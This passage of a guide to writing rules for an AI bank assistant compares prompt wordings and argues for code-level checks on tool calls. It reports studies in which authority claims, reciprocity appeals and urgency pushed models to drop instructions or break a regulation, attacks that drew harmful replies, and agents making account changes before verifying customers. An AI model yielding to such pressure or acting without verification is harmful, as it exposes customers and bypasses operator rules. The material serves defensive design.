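At depth 3, the other five models met every requirement in at most 6.0% of prompts. For the two best models, the share of individual requirements met fell sharply at the first level of nesting and then stayed about the same. Fully correct replies continued to decline, probably partly because deeper prompts have more requirements to meet.

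These requirements concern a reply's format and wording, not branches such as "if the payment is over $500, and if it is after 8 p.m., call the night desk." Mao and Chen's results are a reason to test nested branches carefully, but they don't show how often a model would take the wrong one.

### Anthropic's middle course

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two opposite mistakes. Some developers try to control exact behavior with complex if-else logic, which breaks easily and is hard to maintain. Others give vague guidance that doesn't describe a good result, or that assumes the model has information it lacks. Anthropic calls the level of detail between these extremes the "right altitude".

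Developers can find the right level of detail by starting with a minimal prompt on the best available model, then adding instructions or examples to fix the failures they see. A minimal prompt can still be long, because the model needs enough information to behave as intended. Anthropic advises against listing every edge case. For Claude 5 models, it later gave similar advice that skills shouldn't constrain the agent too tightly, "except in highly important areas".

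A prompt can attach conditions to specific actions and leave the rest of the conversation to the model. The bank-assistant prompt in *SOPBench* (2025), a benchmark of standard operating procedures, lists what must be true before each action. For example, a user must have authenticated the administrator password before setting a new one. A general rule tells the assistant to check all the conditions in the specified order, and to explain and decline if one fails.

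### The bank's dispute procedure, both ways

Suppose the bank is in the United States, its assistant also answers the phone, and the bank requires written confirmation of errors that customers report orally. Here is the dispute file as a list of steps:

```
DISPUTES.MD, AS STEPS
1. Find the transaction.
2. Ask the customer what went wrong.
3. If the payment is more than $500, pass the case to a colleague,
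   apologize for the wait and stop.
4. If the customer reported the error by phone, explain that the
   bank needs written confirmation and give the address.
5. Read the claim back and ask the customer to confirm it.
6. File the claim.
7. Tell the customer when to expect a result.
```

The outcome-first version keeps two of the steps:

```
DISPUTES.MD, AS OUTCOMES
Goal: the bank has an accurate claim, or a colleague has the case.

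The task succeeds when the claim matches the transaction and the customer's account of what went wrong, and the customer knows what happens next and when.

Limit: the largest dispute you may settle alone is $500. Pass larger
ones to a colleague and apologize for the wait.

Required steps:
- If a customer reports an error by phone, explain during that call
  that the bank needs written confirmation, and give the address.
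  Do this even if you pass the case on.
- Get the customer's confirmation of the claim before you file it.

Stop rule: if you can't identify the transaction, ask for the
smallest missing detail. If that doesn't help, pass the case on.
```

The first version has its steps in the wrong order. If the disputed payment is $900, the assistant stops at step 3 and never explains the written confirmation, even though the customer has already reported the error. Moving step 4 above step 3 would fix this. The second version avoids the mistake by stating when the assistant must explain the confirmation, but its author could have forgotten that requirement just as easily. The second version is also longer, so an outcome-first prompt won't always save tokens.

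The table explains which steps the bank should keep.

| Step | Keep it as a step? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the transaction before asking what went wrong | No | Either order can produce the same claim |
| Explain the written confirmation during the call | Yes | Regulation E sets the time, and the filed claim doesn't show whether it happened |
| Get the customer's confirmation before filing | Yes | Afterward, the wrong claim may already be in the system |
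| Verify identity before changing an account | Yes, in account-rules.md | A later check can't prevent an unauthorized change |
| Tell the customer when to expect a result | No | The success criteria already cover it |

Regulation E doesn't require the customer to confirm the draft claim, so the third row is the bank's own choice. The bank could drop it if wrong claims turn out to be rare and easy to correct.

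Other legal duties come after the conversation. If an investigation takes longer than 10 business days, or 20 for a new account, the bank generally has to credit the disputed amount provisionally, with interest where applicable. Examiners have found banks that gave this credit late, left out the interest or didn't give the credit at all, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. The bank has three business days after finishing the investigation to report the result. If it finds no error, the report must be in writing and mention the customer's right to request the documents the bank used, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

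If the assistant also handles open claims, the bank should write these duties as outcomes with exact deadlines, such as "the customer has a provisional credit by the tenth business day". The model can't infer the bank's legal duties from the goal of being helpful, but it doesn't need step-by-step instructions for meeting them.

The exceptions also belong in the file. Under the official interpretation from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a bank doesn't have to give provisional credit if the written confirmation takes more than 10 business days to reach the right place. So a customer who was never told the correct address could wait longer for the money, even if the assistant filed an accurate claim.

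The bank could find out which other steps it can delete by following OpenAI's advice to start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions at a time, and rerun the same tests. Those tests would need to check the transcript and the log of tool calls, because a test that checked only the filed claim would pass a prompt that never mentioned written confirmation.

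## Do statements of fact work better than commands?

There is no good evidence that statements generally work better than commands. The main evidence for statements comes from translated prompts, where rewriting one rule as a list of facts made models more consistent across languages. In English, direct commands do well, and so do statements that make the requirement clear.

Only the grammar is at issue here. For the bank's assistant, "Never use the refund tool" and "Refund tool: disabled" set the same limit.

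### Mason's experiments in four languages

In *Arbiter*, Mason searched Claude Code's prompt for contradictions. Mason's later paper, *Imperative Interference* (March 2026), tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1 behaved when they received the same 56 blocks in English, Mandarin, French or Spanish.

Mason could remove 22 of the blocks without breaking the tools or the security rules. Each of these got a probe, which consists of a user message that should trigger the behavior the block calls for and a way to score the reply from 0 to 1. The user messages were all in English, and each probe ran three times.

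The best language depended on the model. Haiku averaged 0.853 in English and 0.736 in Spanish, while Mistral did worst in English (0.726) and best in Mandarin (0.819).

Mason then removed blocks from Haiku's prompt one at a time. In English, every removal lowered the average score, but in Spanish most removals raised it. Removing the ban on time estimates, for example, lowered the English score by 0.140 and raised the Spanish one by 0.078. When Mason removed blocks in pairs, the average change was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. Mason concluded that the instructions support one another in English and compete in Spanish.

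Mason then rewrote a block that restricted which tools the agent could use while committing code, turning its conditional text into a flat list with entries such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools." The variance of the scores across languages, averaged over the four models, fell from 0.157 to 0.029, a drop of 81%. None of the 21 probes for unchanged blocks showed as large an effect, which gives p = 0.045, the lowest value this test can produce with 21 comparisons. Mason later corrected two minor statistics, which didn't change the result.

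In the last experiment, Mason rewrote three of about eleven commands in Haiku's Spanish prompt. One that began "You must proactively use" became an entry listing the tool as available. The average effect of removing pairs moved from +0.010 to −0.055, closer to the English pattern. Three blocks that Mason hadn't rewritten also switched from competing to supporting.

A more negative number means only that the gap between the full prompt and the shortened ones changed in the full prompt's favor, not that the full prompt worked better.

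### Social force or clearer text?

According to Mason, a command is a social act that exercises authority, and its force differs between languages. Models have learned these conventions from their training text. A series of English commands seems to come from one authority, while the same series in Spanish creates competing obligations, as if several people were giving orders. A statement such as "Status: available" carries no authority, so it can't compete with anything. On this account, fewer commands leave the model with fewer obligations to reconcile, which would explain the change in the blocks that Mason didn't edit.

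A simpler explanation is possible, because the list of facts differed from the original in layout as well as grammar. Mason's second rewrite put the same content in a compact bracketed block and reduced the variance by only 38%, which wasn't significant. Layout may therefore matter more than grammatical mood. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* likewise recommends putting each type of content in its own tags to reduce misinterpretation, whether or not the content consists of commands.

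Translation errors could also explain some of the differences. Gemini Flash translated the prompt, and no native speaker checked the result. In Spanish, the name of the "Explore" agent became an ordinary verb, and Haiku's score on that probe fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The Mandarin version bolded the word "prefer" in another block, and Haiku's score there rose from 0.50 to 1.00. Mason did rule out the Mandarin text's shorter length as an explanation. If length were the cause, padding the text with neutral filler should have made the models disagree more, but it didn't.

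Mason found that conditional instructions ("When X, do Y not Z") varied 2.9 times as much across languages as direct ones ("Do X"). Mason calls the direct ones "declarative", but both kinds are commands. The comparison is a reason to avoid conditional wording, but it doesn't show whether "X: disabled" works better than "Never use X."

The evidence has other limits:

- **One prompt and little data.** Each probe ran only three times, and the experiments on pairs of blocks used only Haiku. Mason didn't test whether the difference between the English and Spanish patterns was statistically significant.
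- **Self-grading.** The model under test judged some of its own answers. Mason's text puts this at 7 of the 22 probes, but a table of costs puts it at 18.
- **Variance isn't adherence.** A rule that a model breaks in every language has no variance. Haiku, which produced most of the effect, did improve, going from 0.00 to 1.00 in Mandarin.
- **No effect on Gemini.** It scored 0.00 in every language before and after the rewrite. (Elsewhere, Mason gives its original Mandarin score on the same instruction as 1.00, which doesn't fit.)

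A literature search found no replication. The bank's situation is also the reverse of Mason's, since its rules are in English and some of its customers write in Spanish. These results therefore give the bank little reason to change its wording.

### One coding rule in four wordings

In a larger experiment, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared different English wordings of McMillan's rule about adding a "@tracked" comment to every new or changed function. They put the rule on the last line of real projects' instruction files and ran 86 tasks three times with each wording. A session passed only if every one of those functions had the comment.

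| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason (an audit system uses the comment) | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition: never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

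A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, followed the rule in at most 1.3% of sessions, whatever the wording.

The conditional version did significantly worse than both direct versions on all three models in the table, although it applied to the same functions. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that "if" makes the agent first judge whether the condition holds, which gives it a chance to overlook the rule. This fits Mason's finding on conditionals, and no translation was involved here.

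The other results depend on the model. Adding a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no difference to Opus 5. Sonnet 5's 17.3% with "never" may be due to the sentence's awkward double negative ("never … without"). A plain "Never use the refund tool" might do much better. Each style was tested with only one wording, so any of these gaps could come from the particular sentence rather than the style.

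The experiment also left out statements, because Tsuchida and colleagues considered that a description doesn't express an explicit policy.

The bank could try the direct form in its dispute file, which currently has the conditional "If a customer reports an error by phone, explain during that call that the bank needs written confirmation." A direct version would be "Explain to every customer who reports an error by phone, during that call, that the bank needs written confirmation."

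### Statements that leave out the requirement

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) show how a statement of fact can fail. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and asked which of five vendors should supply toner. The vendors with an environmental certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others.

One version of the system prompt stated that a regulation "now requires" certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. Ten models chose a certified vendor every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of cases. Another version mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation covering purchases from uncertified vendors and that the legal department "wanted us to be aware." Compliance stayed at 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash but fell to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash.

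The first version, which Okamoto and colleagues call "imperative", is grammatically a statement. It includes the requirement, while the second version leaves the model to infer one. So the experiment counts against replacing "you must" with background information, not against statements in general.

Small changes in the verb had a similar effect. Compliance fell sharply for Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 when "expects" became "recommends." Extra facts could also weaken a clear requirement. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400 (about equal to the savings), Gemini's compliance with the "requires" version dropped from 100% to 34%.

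The statement "The largest dispute you may settle alone is $500" is safe by this standard because it specifies what the assistant may do. "Refund tool: disabled" is less clear because a model could interpret it as a report of a temporary fault.

### Grammar and accuracy

Studies of test questions give no consistent reason to prefer either form. In *The language of prompting* (2023), older models generally did better with questions or commands than with statements, with some exceptions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, found the opposite for Qwen3-8B when it sorted texts into categories such as positive and negative. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher with a statement than with a command, and 3.6 points lower with a question.

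In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) compared instructions phrased as statements, questions, exclamations and commands on ten open-weight models, and no style consistently scored highest. The largest gap was 16.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on a math contest, where statements scored 30.0% and exclamations 13.3%. But the contest has only 30 problems, so that gap is five answers. When the researchers had the model always pick its most likely next token, questions scored highest and the other three styles tied. On a much larger set of school math problems, all four styles scored within a point of one another.

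All three studies varied how a prompt asked for an answer, not how it stated a standing rule that the model could break, so we can infer little from their results about the bank's limits.

### Capitals and strong words

Developers often write "NEVER" or "CRITICAL" when a model ignores a rule. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn et al., 2026) found that capitalizing the part of a prompt that contained the answer led models without a reasoning phase to give it more weight and often answer more accurately, with average gains of up to 9 points. Reasoning models typically changed by less than half a point. The researchers capitalized answers rather than rules, so their results don't show that a model obeys "NEVER" more often than "never."

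Strong wording can also make a model apply an instruction too often. In documentation quoted in *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse a tool if the prompt includes phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool," and advises developers to "dial back any aggressive language." At the bank, a heavily emphasized rule about passing cases to colleagues might lead the assistant to pass on disputes it could have settled. OpenAI similarly advises developers to keep absolute words for rules that have no exceptions.

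Emphasis probably won't make a model follow a rule that conflicts with its defaults. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99% of rules that matched their usual way of writing code. Compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that conflicted with it, regardless of how the prompt encoded them. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a ban requires the model to suppress its default.

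### Claims of authority

Mason's account assumes that models respond to social cues in instructions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. They gave five open-weight models two contradictory instructions in one message, such as arguing that remote work helps productivity and arguing that it harms it. With no other text in the message, the models attempted both in 75% to 97% of cases.

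The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, choosing from 400 phrases of 13 kinds. The most effective kinds were appeals to reciprocity ("I've been patient and understanding with you"), claims of status ("As your system administrator") and orders to drop everything else. Models followed only the second instruction in 74% to 85% of cases with the ten best phrases, and in less than 11% with the ten worst, which presented the task as hypothetical or claimed that other assistants had done it. Nonsense text in the same position had a weaker effect, so the meaning of the phrases mattered.

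But an appeal to reciprocity isn't a command, and Geng and colleagues didn't compare languages or rewrite commands as statements. Their results make Mason's explanation more plausible but don't test it. Their experiments also didn't use a system prompt, so the results don't show that a customer who claims to be a bank manager can override the bank's rules.

Okamoto and colleagues did put the rule in a system prompt, and a deadline was the most effective pressure to break it. With the vaguer wording of the regulation and a small, unlikely fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in all 12 models when an employee said the order was urgent. Blunt claims of authority worked less well on some models. GPT-OSS-120B still followed the regulation in 67% of cases when the employee acknowledged and overruled it.

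Adding an explicit command to the system prompt to follow all laws "regardless of user request" raised average compliance under pressure by 76 points for Grok and 7 for GLM. Even then, only Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance recovered fully under the deadline. The bank should therefore test each wording of its identity check on customers in a hurry, such as one whose flight leaves in an hour and who needs a new card sent to a hotel.

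## Which rules belong in code instead of the prompt?

A rule belongs in code if even one violation would be serious and a program can check compliance from the tool call and the company's records. The bank's identity check and dispute limit both qualify, but its rule about tone doesn't, because no program can reliably decide whether a reply is courteous.

A rule that must never fail should be in code, because a model usually follows the rules in its prompt but not always, as the compliance rates for conflicting instructions show. If the bank's assistant changed 10,000 accounts a day and verified the customer first in 99.5% of cases, it would still change 50 accounts a day without verifying the customer. Better wording might halve that number but couldn't guarantee zero.

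The usual objection to putting rules in code, that code is rigid and customers don't follow a script, applies mainly to code that controls the conversation and much less to code that checks individual actions. For example, a customer disputing a payment may remember halfway through that the bank has an old address, then ask about savings rates. A program that expects a greeting, an identity check, one request and a goodbye will handle this badly.

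### A plain agent, skill files and a state machine

Lim and colleagues tested both kinds of code on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. They compared three designs:

| Design | What the model receives | What code controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | The benchmark's standard system prompt | Nothing |
| Skill files | The same prompt plus three files on banking procedures, conversation and searching (about 4,600 tokens) | Nothing |
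| State machine | The same prompt plus a short instruction for the current phase | The phase, the tools available in it, the order of tasks and the number of retries |

The skill files were in the prompt from the start, so the agent couldn't fail to open them. The state machine moved through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation.

Each design had one attempt at each task and passed only if the agent made every required tool call and the final database matched the target. This is a strict measure, because a typical task needed eight database changes and one wrong detail could fail the task.

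The researchers also varied how the agent got the bank's policies. In one setting, the prompt contained exactly the documents the task required. In the other, the agent had to search a collection of 698 documents, and the results were often incomplete or off topic. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | Documents supplied: plain | Skill files | State machine | Agent searches: plain | Skill files | State machine |
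|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.7 | 49.5 | 38.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.2 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1 | 28.1 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 20.8 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 9.4 |

Neither addition raised average success. The agent with skill files and the plain agent had different results on 144 task attempts, and the agent with skill files did better on 73 of them. It did better on 42.4% of such attempts when the documents were supplied and 62.7% when it had to search.

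Lim and colleagues conclude that skill files substitute for information the agent lacks. If the prompt already contains the right policy, a second description of the procedure adds little and may distract. If search misses the policy, the skill file may be the only place the agent can read it. The second case is closer to real use, because few companies have perfect search.

The difference between the two win rates is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but neither rate differs significantly from 50%. The test also treats results from five models on the same task as independent, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

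Skill files had a more consistent effect on individual actions. The share of database changes with the correct details rose in all ten combinations of model and setting, by 1 to 11 points. This didn't raise average success, probably because an agent that gets seven changes right instead of six still fails a task that needs eight.

The state machine significantly lowered success on four of the five models when the documents were supplied. With search, the drop was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The design combined phases, restricted tools, a task queue and retry limits, and the researchers didn't test these separately. The results are consistent with the objection about rigid scripts, but they don't show that unexpected requests caused the failures.

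### Why the state machine's identity check could fail

The state machine did not reliably stop the agent from making changes before verifying the customer, even though that guarantee was supposed to make up for its rigidity. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and the documents supplied, the agent made an unauthorized change in 4.4% of tasks, compared with 4.3% for the plain agent. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and search, the rate rose from 2.1% for the plain agent to 9.5% with the state machine.

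The check failed because it ran only when the program selected the execution phase. The program then looked up whether the customer had passed verification and, if not, sent the agent back to the verification phase. But the program inferred the phase from a few facts about the conversation, and sometimes it was wrong. If the agent made a change while the program had classified its task as giving advice or confirming a result, the check never ran.

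Lim and colleagues then gave the plain agent a single rule in code. Whenever the agent tried to change something before a successful identity check, regardless of the phase, the software blocked the call and told the agent to verify the customer. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the documents supplied.

| Design | Tasks with an unauthorized change | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
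|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Plain agent with tool-level check | 0.0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

None of the 467 changes came before verification. A correctly written check guarantees this, so the more informative finding is that task success didn't fall. The cost more than doubled because some conversations got longer.

The plain agent had broken the rule in only about four tasks, so the check rarely had to intervene. A harder test would have used Claude Haiku 4.5, which made unauthorized changes in 41.7% of tasks when the documents were supplied. Skill files reduced that rate to 15.6% but also lowered Haiku's task success from 25.0% to 15.6%. Nobody has measured whether Haiku could recover if the check blocked that many calls.

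### A check for the bank's assistant

In the bank's software, every tool call could go through a function like this one:

```
def call_tool(tool, args):
    try:
        if tool in ACCOUNT_CHANGES:
            owner = bank.account(args.account_id).owner
            if session.verified_customer != owner:
                return "Refused: verify the account holder first."
        if tool == "file_claim":
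            payment = bank.payment(args.payment_id)
            if payment.amount > DISPUTE_LIMIT:
                return "Refused: pass this case to a colleague."
    except Exception:
        return "Refused: the check could not run."
    return run(tool, args)
```

The function gets the amount and the account's owner from the bank's records, not from the model. Only the verification tool can set `verified_customer`, so neither the assistant nor the customer can pass the check by claiming that verification has happened. If a record is missing, the function rejects the call. The software also copies `DISPUTE_LIMIT` into disputes.md, so the prompt and the code always have the same limit.

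This check runs each time the assistant tries to act, so it works in whatever order the customer brings things up, even if they switch from a dispute to an address change and back.

The bank has to choose the tools in `ACCOUNT_CHANGES` carefully. Lim and colleagues counted a transfer to a human agent as a change that required verification. If a bank blocked such transfers until the customer was verified, customers who can't pass the identity check couldn't reach a human agent, and they may need one more than anyone else.

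The identity rule should also stay in the prompt. Otherwise, the assistant would tell the customer that the change was under way before the code refused it.

### Turning a written policy into checks

A bank has dozens of such rules, and somebody has to translate them into code. Several groups tried this in 2026 on customer-service benchmarks where the policy is a written document that the tools often don't enforce.

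In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks by hand for an airline. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the policy and used ordinary code to find faulty ones. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) had a model draft rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and then corrected the rules by hand.

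| Study | Domain | Violations, without and with checks | Tasks passed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | Not reported | 29.6%, 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline | 66.3%, 2.6% of changes | 39.2%, 47.6% (not significant) |
| Yu and colleagues | Retail | 30.8%, 6.9% of changes | 52.4%, 50.2% (not significant) |
| Sankar and colleagues | Airline, retail and telecom | At least 33 calls, 0 calls | 72.7%, 70.9% (not significant) |

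Checks can raise task success because a forbidden change often ruins the task. In Reddy and colleagues' baseline runs with GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any error message, so the agent had no sign that it had made a mistake.

The checks can be wrong. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but their baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness." Likewise, the Lean proofs show that the software applies the formal rules correctly, but not that those rules match the written policy.

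Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the rules their model extracted for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer had structural faults. The retail policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could not have authenticated any customer. Their compiler removed those two tools from the rule.

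Other faults appear only in use. In a trial with a phone company's policy, the instruction to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers found the error by running the rules on recorded conversations. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The bank could likewise test any new check on its own logs before turning it on.

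Correct rules can also block useful work. On workplace-messaging tasks, one of Yu and colleagues' rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links the user had named. The rule stopped malicious instructions hidden in messages, but task success without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many legitimate tasks required the agent to use a link or channel it had found by reading. The bank's assistant would have the same problem if it could use only payment details the customer had typed.

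The wording of a refusal also matters. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that included the broken rule and a hint. With the explanation, agents made 719 blocked calls instead of 983, and fixed the problem and completed the action 48 times instead of 34. The refusals in the bank's function therefore include what the assistant should do next.

Yu and colleagues' audit suggests caution about having a second model review each call to save a bank from writing rules. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 calls that their code had already checked, and the model and the code disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the model was wrong about a fact that the records settled, such as whether a flight had already departed. The code was wrong in 3. Most of the rest were questions of interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. Writing rules in code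 is useful partly because the bank would have to answer such questions first.

### Procedures that don't involve a change

A tool-level check can't block mistakes the agent makes in conversation. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try, and confirm that the fix worked, often without changing anything itself.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured how often GPT 5.4 completed such tasks in all four attempts. The rate was 19.3% with no help, 20.2% when a second model reviewed each proposed change, and 61.4% with the paper's own system, which turns the policy into a map of required steps. Before each reply to the customer, a second model compares the conversation with the map and tells the agent which step comes next.

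Tracking the steps outside the agent seems to have helped. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent succeeded on 25.0% with no help, 32.5% with the map in its own system prompt, and 67.5% with the full system.

The idea of guiding a model with a separate record of its progress dates to at least 2024, when *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents* (Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito, 2025) was first released. The paper applied the idea to an adventure game. The researchers wrote rules such as "the player can't enter the cave before visiting the market" in formal logic, and software turned them into an automaton, a small state machine guaranteed to follow those rules. In each turn, one model reported what had just happened in the story, the automaton selected the next instruction, and another model wrote the next passage. This agent followed the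 rules about order at least 96% of the time on every task, while an agent without the automaton scored as low as 14.67%.

The automaton's logic was correct, but it relied on a model to detect whether the player had reached the market. Lim and colleagues' state machine had a similar weakness because it depended on an interpretation of the conversation that could be wrong.

Kang and colleagues' system did much better than that state machine, perhaps because it gives advice instead of taking tools away and can track several open requests. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different tasks and models. The system also can't guarantee compliance, because it blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, and an agent that immediately tries again can get through. It costs about $0.40 per conversation, far more than a few lines of code.

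The bank could use a guide like this for a long troubleshooting procedure, but it would still need the tool-level check for account changes.

### What code cannot check

The checks described above cover tool calls, not what the assistant says. Sankar and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make an agent say something harmful. In customer-service and travel conversations, these attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checks in place and 41.0% without them.

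Code can run simple checks on text, such as counting words or searching for a postal address. Most of the bank's rules therefore have one part that code can check and another that takes judgment.

| Rule | What code can check | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before a change | The verified customer owns the account | Whether someone else has picked up the phone |
| Settle disputes of up to $500 | The amount of the payment | Whether three small charges are really one dispute |
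| Explain the written confirmation | The address appears in the transcript | Whether the caller is reporting an error at all |
| Keep answers under 80 words | The number of words | What to leave out |
| Be plain and courteous | A list of banned phrases | Nearly everything else |

Tact is particularly hard to turn into a rule. "I'm so sorry this happened to you" suits a customer who has lost their savings to fraud but sounds odd after a duplicate $4 charge. A program could require an apology whenever the assistant hands over a case, but it couldn't tell whether the apology sounded sincere.

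Relevance is hard to check in code. Suppose a customer disputes one of two payments to the same shop and the assistant files a claim for the other. The customer is verified and the amount is under the limit, so the call passes both checks. The confirmation step in disputes.md may catch the mistake. In the bank's app, code could enforce that step by showing the claim with a button and accepting only a claim that exactly matches what the customer approved. Sankar and colleagues' system ties each confirmation to one specific action in this way. On the phone, a model would have to interpret the customer's "yes", so code could no longer guarantee that the customer had approved the claim.

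A check also can't stop the assistant from telling the customer that a blocked change went through. The bank could reduce this risk by having its software, not the model, send the message that confirms an address change. The assistant would still write the rest of the conversation, including the explanation of why the bank refused a request, so the instructions on tone would matter most when a request is refused.
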